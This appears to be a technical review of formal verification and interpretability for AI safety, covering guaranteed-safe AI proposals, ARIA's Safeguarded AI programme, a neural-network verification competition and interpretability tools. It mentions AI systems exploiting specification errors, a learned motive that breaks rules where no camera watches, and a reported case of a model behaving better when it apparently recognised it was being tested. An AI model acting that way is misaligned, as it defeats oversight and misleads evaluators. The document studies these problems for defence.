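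The weaker part determines the strength of the guarantee. For each encounter with a pedestrian,

P(too close to a real pedestrian) ≤ P(the car breaks the rule) + P(the network misses the pedestrian)

If a proof limits the first probability to one in a billion and tests limit the second to one in 10,000, the total is still about one in 10,000. The second figure is a statistical estimate with all the limits of testing. Supporting it at 95% confidence would require testing about 30,000 randomly chosen pedestrians without a miss, by the 3/n approximation.

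Even that figure may be too optimistic once a planner uses the rule. The rule does not restrict the planner where the network misses a pedestrian, so a planner that searches for the fastest permitted route can favour routes past pedestrians the network misses. The miss rate on those routes may be higher than in the tests.

Designers can sometimes avoid learned concepts in the specification by writing the rule for the whole system. "The car does not collide with anyone" refers to bodies and positions in the world model, so the designers do not have to define a correct classification of a camera image. They still have to account for failures to recognise pedestrians, but they do so in the world model instead of the specification, and there they can at least give an error rate for the camera and the network.

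### Why learning the specification does not remove the difficulty

If individual concepts are hard to write down, developers might let a machine learn the entire specification from human feedback. In reward learning, an algorithm uses people's choices or ratings to infer a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much people want them. If the reward function were right, proving that the AI respects it would also prove that the AI respects people's preferences.

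But the data usually fit many reward functions. If a driver always stops at red lights, the data look the same whether she cares about other people or only about fines. A system that learned the second motive would run red lights where there is no camera. More observations of the same kind would not reveal her motive, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite results showing that for most sources of data the ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Testers have the same problem when two models behave identically on every test they run.

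The inference also depends on assumptions about the people who supply the data. If an algorithm is designed on the assumption that people always choose what they want most, it will treat their mistakes as preferences. For example, a person who keeps forgetting to take a medicine would seem not to want it.

The learned reward function is usually a neural network too, so people cannot read it to check which motive it encodes. A verifier might prove that the AI satisfies this function, but people would not know what the proof guaranteed.

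Optimisation makes the errors worse. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks what people want in ordinary circumstances can stop doing so once someone optimises for it. In a simple model, each option's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same spread. On average, half of any option's score is then error, so an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Searching through more options finds higher scores, which contain larger errors on average.

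For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues exclude specifications with no upper limit. An AI that has satisfied "keep the risk below one in a million" has no reason to push further, but it could pursue "make people as happy as possible" forever. A limit gives the AI less reason to exploit the errors, though it may still do so if it struggles to reach the limit.

Another approach keeps the AI uncertain about its goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the AI and a human play a game with a shared reward function that only the human knows. This gives the AI reason to ask questions and accept correction. But it still has to interpret what the human does, so ambiguous data and wrong assumptions about people are still problems.

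Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to safety also need a formal statement of what the system should aim for. They expect better AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates conflict. Finding these conflicts seems the most promising, because it gives people concrete cases to judge. For example, the AI could expose the difference between the two drivers by presenting a red light without a camera. People would still have to notice any mistake that all the candidates share.

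### How far the objections reach

In 2024 critics of the proposal objected that a proof applies to a mathematical description and never to the physical world. No car, for example, comes with a proof that it will not crash. The proposal's reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This answers the logical point, and the (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation is a simple case of such a guarantee. But in most settings ε can only be found by comparing the model's predictions with data, so the conclusion about the real world rests partly on a statistical estimate. The critics are right about that, though an estimate with explicit assumptions may still be better than what developers have now.

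A second dispute concerns complexity. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, a verifier would need a model of the human body and detailed measurements to start it from, and biologists have neither. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and whose comments the paper acknowledges, makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Two of the paper's authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had earlier proposed requiring proofs from DNA synthesis machines that their products are safe for humans. He thinks this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

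Defenders answer that they have simpler tasks in mind. A synthesiser could refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, or every sequence without a digital signature from a regulator. Proving that it does so involves the machine's software and hardware and requires no model of the human body, so the reply succeeds for such machines. However, the objection still holds, at least for now, against three other systems that Dalrymple and colleagues describe: an AI that would bound the risk of harm from any given sequence, a medical adviser whose world model covers human physiology, and an AI that would design interventions to stabilise the climate.

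Some also argue that good world models must be possible because a seriously dangerous AI would need one. It could not carry out complicated plans reliably without an accurate picture of the world, and if an AI can have such a picture, people should be able to build one too. This argument has two weaknesses. The AI's picture may be stored in weights that nobody can read. A dangerous AI also needs to predict the world only well enough for one plan to work, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try.

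Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it, since developers have to convince everyone that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and giving reasons why each thing would or would not happen. The paper's general reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them.

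Testers also make an assumption, that use will resemble the test, but this does not show that the assumptions in a world model are likely to be true. A model for a household robot contains thousands of claims about floors, furniture and people, and a proof may depend on any of them. Unlike threat modelling, a verifier can check every combination of events in the model, including those that nobody would think to list. This is worth the effort when the model is small enough for people to trust. Where the model is poor, a careful list of threats may provide most of the benefit for much less work.

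Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection is that even a small language model has far too many weights for formal tools to handle. The framework partly avoids this problem by checking outputs instead of weights, which works well when the output is a program or a plan and there is time to check it. A controller that must react within milliseconds leaves little time for a new proof at each step, so developers would have to verify the controller in advance or rely on a backup.

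Critics also ask how anyone could know that a proof describes the actual machine, which might contain a faulty part or a hidden back door. Ammann treats this as an open problem in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme. A proof can reassure people in another organisation only if they have good reason to think it concerns the system they are using. Users of a chatbot that runs on a company's servers have no direct way to check this.

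### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice led by people who wrote the proposal. Dalrymple directed it at first. ARIA's original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI systems. One part of the programme would develop the mathematical tools, another would use machine learning to build models and verifiable systems, and a third would test them in real applications. The aim was to give AI the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

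Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team wanted to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid using many AI agents that learn and make local decisions. Grid operators had been unwilling to adopt this technique because it lacked safety guarantees, so the team's plan included writing rigorous safety specifications.

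In late 2025 the agency stopped the machine-learning part of the programme before choosing teams for its main phase. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon appear anyway. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools.

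ARIA then changed the programme's applications as well. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. Cybersecurity is now the main field. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser.

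Ammann also gives a political reason for the change. The original plan depended on countries agreeing to deploy powerful AI only through a gatekeeper, and she now thinks a timely agreement is less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, has shifted to making society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software and hardware.

There is good evidence that proofs can help here. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which expert testers attacked real systems, including a manned helicopter, that ran formally verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system. The verified components withstood the sustained attacks. Such verification used to take so much human labour that it rarely extended to large systems, but she expects AI to reduce the labour needed.

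Software suits the method because people wrote the rules of its environment, so a world model can be nearly complete. The model still leaves some things out, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

The change of plan does not settle the dispute about world models. The agency cites the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, and it does not report that attempts to model power grids or supply chains failed. But its new priority is in an area where the critics had always expected proofs to work. The critics had also predicted that AI would help more with finding proofs than with writing models and specifications. Ammann's plan partly supports that prediction, because as machines take over the proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people still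 have to examine carefully.

Secure software also addresses only part of the original problem. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not see it as a substitute for making AI itself safe. A verified firewall could protect a water company from an attack by any AI but would not stop a chatbot from giving a user dangerous advice.

### World models that an agent learns and checks

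For physical settings, some researchers hope to have the AI learn a world model that a verifier can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this. It contains no new experiments, but it builds on earlier work in which researchers learned world models and measured how far they differed from the true environment.

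Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting workers or other robots. The process would run as follows:

1. A person states the task in formal logic, roughly "eventually deliver the package, and always avoid collisions", and software turns the formula into a reward function.
2. The robot learns to act and, at the same time, learns a simplified model of the warehouse.
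3. A verifier checks the robot's policy against the formula in that model and estimates how reliable the model is in each area.
4. If the safety margin becomes too small, the verifier rejects risky changes to the policy or sends the robot to collect more data.

Suppose the robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has hardly been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because the prediction rests on too little data. The agenda replaces the single value of ε assumed in the earlier calculation with local estimates that change as the robot learns.

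Such estimates reflect only what is in the data. A forklift that crosses the main corridor once a month may never appear in the training data, yet the corridor would look well explored. Delgrange also acknowledges that current estimates of model error are overly cautious and often assume that the robot's behavior stays the same, which is not true of a robot that keeps learning.

The most ambitious part of the agenda deals with surroundings nobody anticipated. If a corridor is blocked, a language model would revise the specification and write a new world model as a program, and a verifier would look for inconsistencies and return any counterexamples. Delgrange warns that the checks may be slow and that errors can grow as the model and the specification drift over repeated revisions. For a safety claim, drift in the specification is more serious than drift in the world model. A verifier catches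 a bad plan by comparing it with the specification, so if the language model has weakened the rule against collisions, the plan will pass. People would have to prevent the language model from changing that rule, or check every change themselves.

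## What can formal verification prove about a trained network?

Verifying a fast controller in advance means proving something about the trained network itself. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula, so a verifier can calculate what it does to a whole set of inputs.

### Inputs, properties and answers

A verifier takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a property that the outputs must have. The set can be infinite, for example every image in which each pixel value is within ε of the corresponding value in a given photograph. A network is locally robust at that photograph if it gives the same label to every image in the set.

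Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, express this in terms of bounds. Suppose the photograph shows a stop sign and the network computes a score for each kind of sign. The verifier finds a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each score over the whole set. The network is robust if

l(stop) > u(k) for every other sign k

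Developers can also choose a narrower property to verify. Wang and colleagues point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. Proofs take a lot of computing, so they focus on ruling out the dangerous mistake. People have to judge which mistakes matter, because the network's weights don't show this.

The verifier then returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks the property) or no answer within the time limit.

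### Solving constraints

Most networks that people verify are built from ReLU units, which compute h = max(0, z). A constraint solver treats each unit as a choice between two cases, either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. It then adds the negation of the property and searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that no solution exists, it has proved the property.

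Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, that both lie between 0 and 1:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

To prove that y is at most 1.5, the solver searches for inputs with y > 1.5. If h1 is active and h2 is not, y equals x1 − x2, which cannot exceed 1. The reverse case is the same with the inputs swapped. If both units are active or both inactive, x1 must equal x2, so y is 0. No case gives y > 1.5, which proves the property.

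A person might notice that this network computes the distance between its two inputs and see immediately that y is at most 1. The solver derives the same bound without using this fact.

### Passing bounds through the layers

Going through every case is slow, so verifiers usually start by passing ranges through the network, one layer at a time. In the simplest version, each range is an interval:

1. Both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie between −1 and 1.
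2. Both h1 and h2 therefore lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 is sound, but it is too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5. h1 is 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and h2 is 1 only when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, so they can't both be 1 at once. The intervals bound each unit separately, without accounting for their shared inputs.

The verifier can recover this information by splitting the input set in two. In the half where x1 is at least x2, h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The same bound holds in the other half. Since the inputs 1 and 0 give exactly 1, the true maximum is 1, and a single split is enough to prove the property.

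Better bounds can make even that split unnecessary. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, so h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Adding these cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1. CROWN, a widely used family of methods, uses such lines. In larger networks the lines fit less closely and the slack builds up from layer to layer, so the strongest tools combine them with splitting.

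Failing to prove a property therefore does not mean that the property is false. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too loose, but that they work well in practice.

### Why the number of cases explodes

A ReLU unit is undecided if some permitted inputs make it active and others do not. Each undecided unit has two possible states, so k of them can have up to 2ᵏ combinations, or about a billion for 30 units. A network with 300 units, which is small by modern standards, could in principle require checking about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

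Verifiers rarely have to check every combination of unit states. If the bounds for one branch already prove the property, the verifier can skip the cases within it. Some combinations are impossible, and many units stay in the same state across a small input set.

Probably no method can avoid the explosion for every network, however. Deciding whether a ReLU network can break a property of this kind is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that illustrates the difficulty. Its designer started with 3-SAT puzzles, in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and converted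 each one into a ReLU network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and 3-SAT is itself NP-complete.

This result concerns the hardest cases. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables each.

### Where testing ends and sound bounds begin

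Dalrymple and colleagues place verifiers on a scale according to the strength of the guarantee:

| Level | Verifier | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | None |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests | Testing |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | Testing |
| 3 | Randomly filled test templates | Testing |
| 4 | An automated search that uses only inputs and outputs | Testing |
| 5 | An automated search that also uses internal states | Testing |
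| 6 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | Coverage in the limit |
| 7 | Level 6, with the search directed at likely failures | Coverage in the limit |
| 8 | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time | Measured coverage |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero | Sound bound |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | Sound bound |

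Ordinary testing ends at level 5, where the search examines the network's internals but still tries one input at a time. Sound bounds begin at level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require level 8 or higher.

The scale does not measure how informative a guarantee is. The interval bound of 2 in the example belongs at level 9 because it is certain to hold, even though it does not prove the property.

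A tool can be called a verifier and still not belong at level 9. SobolBox, one of the programs in the 2026 competition, searches for the largest and smallest outputs and reports that a property holds if those it finds stay within the limits. The competition counts these results alongside proofs, but they are test results, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

### What the tools achieved in 2026

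VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verification tools, which the organisers run on equally priced cloud hardware. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2026 competition had 11 teams and 30 sets of problems, up from eight teams and 25 sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

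The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. Its results on six of the sets show the range of networks and properties:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules for advising turns | 186 | 139 | 47 |
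| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Safety throughout a bounded state space | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for a range of sentence vectors | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to an image | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to an image | 200 | 127 | 33 |
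| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet the winner proved every property it was given for VGG16. A change to a few pixels can leave most units in a fixed state, so a large network may need few splits if the input set is narrow.

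The success rates do not measure how well the tools would do on typical images either. For the transformers and the classifiers with 100 classes, the designers removed problems that a basic method could already solve. For the transformers, they also removed images where an attack had found a counterexample.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools in the main track, including one for the winner. Agate, which finished last, had 955, and its developer blames a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Vibecheck, which finished second, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

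The organisers want to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a simpler program can check. For now, anyone who relies on one of these results usually has to trust the verifier that produced it.

### Why attention is harder

Transformers, the networks behind chat assistants, rely on attention, which is harder to verify than ReLU units. A ReLU unit becomes linear once the verifier fixes whether it is active. Attention multiplies activations by each other and converts scores into weights with exponentials and division. Splitting the problem into cases can narrow the ranges of these values but does not make the calculation linear.

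Simple bounds also lose important relationships between values. Attention weights always add up to 1, but if the verifier tracks only a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for each of two weights, it must allow both to be 0.8 at once. This overestimate then passes into the next layer.

The α,β-CROWN team made the competition's vision transformers small for this reason, with two or three layers and three attention heads, each of which performs one attention operation. The team also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a number calculated from the current input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training. The networks label only about 60% of images correctly on a standard test with ten classes. The property allows each pixel value to change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

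Even so, most tools left many of these problems unsolved. The 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are a safer measure of what is possible than the result from ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 problems. The designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always reported a proof would be hard to catch on this set. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other networks.

### Proving steering properties between recorded conditions

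A range of pixel changes is a poor model of fog or darkness, because a range wide enough to include a night-time image also includes countless images that no camera could produce. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, September 2026) uses a much narrower set in its study of steering networks.

They recorded pairs of images from the same positions in a driving simulator, one in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined the blend

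x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

A single number, s, sets the strength of the disturbance, so the verifier handles one unknown at each position instead of thousands of pixels. The verifier covers every strength between the two recordings.

The researchers trained two networks for a simulated highway and two for a city road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network only on clear conditions and the other on all four conditions. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units. Each learned to imitate a larger network that the researchers did not try to verify.

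To decide how much steering error was acceptable, they estimated how far a constant error would carry the car sideways:

sideways distance = v²T² · Δδ / (2L)

Here v is the speed, L is the distance between the axles, Δδ is the steering error in radians and T is how long the error lasts. The car had 2.19 feet of room on each side and travelled at 20 mph. With T set to 1.85 seconds, the car could tolerate an average error of about 0.84 degrees.

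The verifier split the range of s into 16 parts at each position, calculated the largest average change in steering along the road, and compared that change with the tolerance. The researchers then compared the verifier's result with three simulated laps in each condition.

The verification results matched the driving test results in all six disturbed cases on the highway and in four of six on the city road. In the other two, the verifier did not certify a network that had stayed in its lane in fog and at night. All five disturbed cases that it certified passed the driving test.

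The two refusals reflected real violations of the limit, not loose bounds. The verifier allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to differ at each of the 133 positions along the road, and the researchers found combinations that pushed the average error over the limit. The simulator applies each condition evenly, so no lap could have contained such a combination. Ten possible strengths at each position would give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive, whereas the calculation took minutes.

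The city network trained only in clear weather had a calculated steering error of 0.37 times the tolerance in low sun at full strength, but 1.87 times the tolerance at a strength of 0.60. In fog, the error was 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.01 times at a strength of 0.41. A check of only the recorded conditions would have certified the network in both low sun and fog.

Ghalan and colleagues say these intermediate peaks explain why the network left its lane on every lap in fog and low sun. That explanation is doubtful, because those laps took place at full strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. The criterion seems to leave out something that affects actual driving. The researchers have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so the failures predicted there remain unconfirmed.

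They also chose T using the highway results, so the city road is the fairer test. A blend of clear and foggy images may differ from real light fog. The study shows that a proof can cover conditions between those recorded, but gives only limited evidence that these proofs predict whether a car stays in its lane.

### From an output to an outcome

The steering proofs concern the numbers a network produces for a set of images. Each number is a change from the same network's steering in clear weather, so a network that steered badly in every condition could pass. A conclusion about the car also depends on the formula for sideways movement, the value of T and the recorded camera positions. In general, a verifier needs a world model to work out what a network's outputs would cause.

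Some competition problems include a small world model. For the safety certificates, the designers combined the controller with equations describing how the system moves. The verifier checks that every state the certificate approves is safe and is followed by another approved state. If both properties hold and the equations are right, a system that starts in an approved state stays safe at every later step.

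In another set, the verifier has to prove that a controller keeps a drone stable. The designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small trained network, which is easier for verifiers to handle. A proof about this system is exact, but it applies to a learned approximation of the drone's motion.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verification methods treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round each result, and the rounding can depend on the order of the calculation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different outputs on different hardware or software.

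This caused a problem for the competition. Earlier rules allowed a counterexample to miss the exact limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to meet the input limits exactly, and the organisers calculate its output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required range by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

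Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because results very close to a limit can still depend on how the computer runs the network. Developers can reduce this danger by proving a stricter limit than they need. In the two-input example, the true maximum is 1 and the limit is 1.5, a gap far larger than any rounding error. Some tools can also include rounding in their bounds. PyRAT, for example, can do so when it runs on an ordinary processor, but not on a graphics chip.

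### Small networks and local properties

Critics are largely right that verification works only for small networks and for properties close to particular inputs. A proof that a network recognises one photograph of a stop sign after small changes does not cover a different photograph. The safety certificates cover a whole state space, but they have only two to six input variables and a few thousand parameters. Nothing in the competition comes close to proving anything about the text that a large chat assistant writes.

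Defenders reply that developers can design systems to be verifiable. The steering study did this by training small networks to imitate large ones. It also found that adding layers instead of widening them made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide for the same number of units. Developers can also train a network to have tight bounds, though this can reduce accuracy. One competition network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and provably still does so for 66.0% after any such change. When the training allows changes of up to 8/255, these figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

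In theory, many such designs are possible. The *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes results showing that when a network can't be verified with simple intervals, there is another network that behaves almost identically and can be. However, the known construction is likely to produce an exponentially large network.

Another reply is to verify a system one component at a time. Suppose a car's camera network estimates its position in the lane and a small controller steers. A verifier might prove that the car stays in its lane whenever the estimate is accurate to within 20 centimetres. The developers then only need to show that the estimate is that accurate, though they may have to rely on tests, as with recognising pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many AI components have no formal specification, and point to methods that automatically divide a system and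 work out what each part must guarantee to the others.

Developers can also replace a network with ordinary software wherever they know how to write it. This may make a proof much easier, but it does not help with tasks that only a trained network does well.

The competition's two sentence classifiers show how far the component approach can currently be applied to language. An unverified large language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the vector. One classifier deals with medical questions, and the other recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, and the verifier's task is to prove that the network gives the right class everywhere in the smallest box containing all their vectors.

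The winner found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although these are vectors that need not correspond to any real sentence. A proof for a box may also fail to cover a new rewording, which may fall outside the box. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. A proof about such a filter would cover its decisions within the boxes, but not the chatbot's replies to the requests the filter lets through.

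## How is a mechanism explained, and how far can the explanation be trusted?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a network works, such as how a filter tells requests apart. A proof that the filter classifies requests correctly does not provide this explanation. Most of the researchers' tools are trained, so an explanation can fail because the tool misrepresents the network, as well as because people misread the tool.

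### More features than neurons

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the usual account of why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things: the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. An activation vector x, which is a list of n numbers, is then a sum

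x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how strongly that feature is active, and m is much larger than n. For any one input, nearly all the aⱼ are zero.

Suppose two neurons represent three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Each neuron then responds to at least two of the features. A feature's strength is read by projecting the activation vector x onto the feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU unit turns the negative readings into 0, which gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the reading for each is 0.5, half its true strength. This interference does little harm as long as features rarely occur together.

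Superposition remains a hypothesis. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote in March 2025 that they were unsure whether a model has a set of "true concepts" to find.

### Looking for one property

A probe needs only one direction, so its developers do not have to find all the features. They label examples of a property, such as harmful intent in a user's request, and choose which layer to read and how to combine readings across tokens, the fragments a model divides text into. Smith and colleagues got their best results by using the highest reading from any token in the prompt.

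An accurate probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property it is meant to detect. Smith and colleagues used harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. A probe could have separated the two groups by their brackets, so the researchers made the formatting uniform.

### Breaking activations into features

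A sparse autoencoder searches for many features at once, without labels. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

z = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here φ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries of z to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature, and the matching entry of z is its strength. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

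‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which discourages using many features at once.

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a single feature has true strength a and the decoder has found its exact direction, with length 1, training chooses the estimated strength z that minimises (a − z)² + λz, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 appears as 2.5 and a feature of strength 0.4 disappears. Some newer designs drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

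People choose the length of z, the degree of sparsity and the text that produces the activations, and training then finds the features. Each feature's description summarises the passages that activate it, so it records a correlation. Nothing in this procedure tests whether the feature affects the model's answer.

A transcoder has the same form but a different target. Language models contain layers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the activations at each token separately. As Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain, a transcoder takes an MLP's input h and learns to predict the MLP's output:

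W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)

An autoencoder describes the contents of a layer, while a transcoder approximates a calculation the model performs. Both are replacement networks because researchers read their features instead of the model's own neurons.

### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing connects neurons or features into an account of how the model gets from an input to an answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the agreement of subject and verb as a test case. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The procedure is as follows:

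1. Write a second input that reverses the answer, here "The parent", and measure m, the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".
2. Estimate the influence of each unit v as (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v, where x is the original input and x′ the altered one. This is how far the unit's activation moves between the inputs, multiplied by how strongly m responds to it.
3. Keep the units with the most influence.
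4. Fix every other unit at its average activation and see whether the model still prefers the right verb.

The estimate in step 2 can be poor, because a gradient describes small changes and the two inputs may produce very different activations. One remedy is to average the gradient over several points between them. Arora and colleagues do better with RelP, which calculates the gradient as if the nonlinear parts of the network were fixed at their values for the current input. RelP takes one backward pass, compared with ten in their version of the averaging method.

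They score the finished circuit in two ways. Let m_all be the score of the whole model and m_none the score when every unit is at its average. Then

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

Completeness uses the same formula as faithfulness, but with the circuit switched off and the rest of the model running. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m_all is 4, m_none is 0, the circuit alone scores 3.6 and the rest of the model scores 1, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.25. The model would have a second route to the answer that the circuit leaves out. Completeness matters a great deal for safety because blocking one route to a dangerous answer achieves little if another remains.

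### Removing and swapping activations

In step 4, researchers intervene by changing the activations, then observe the output. They can remove a unit's contribution (ablation), add or subtract a direction (steering), or exchange one concept's activation for another's. Unlike the other tools, interventions give direct evidence of cause.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. This shows that the direction affected the behaviour, but not that it represented only evaluation awareness, since it might also have represented some general caution.

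The choice of replacement value matters too. Arora and colleagues note that setting activations to zero can put a network into states it never reaches in ordinary operation, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. They therefore mostly replace activations with averages.

| Tool | What training supplies | What people supply | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | One direction | A property, labelled examples, a layer | Correlation |
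| Sparse autoencoder | Many features | Size, sparsity, text | Correlation |
| Transcoder | Features that imitate an MLP | Size, sparsity, text | Correlation, plus a model of the calculation |
| Circuit tracing | Nothing for neurons; the features, if it uses them | A task and a measure of the answer | An estimate of cause |
| Intervention | Sometimes the direction to change | What to change, and to what | Cause |

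### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the model's own computation. Developers of replacement networks have usually judged it by reconstruction error. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder with a small error has found the right features. Nobody knows the right features in a real model, so the researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

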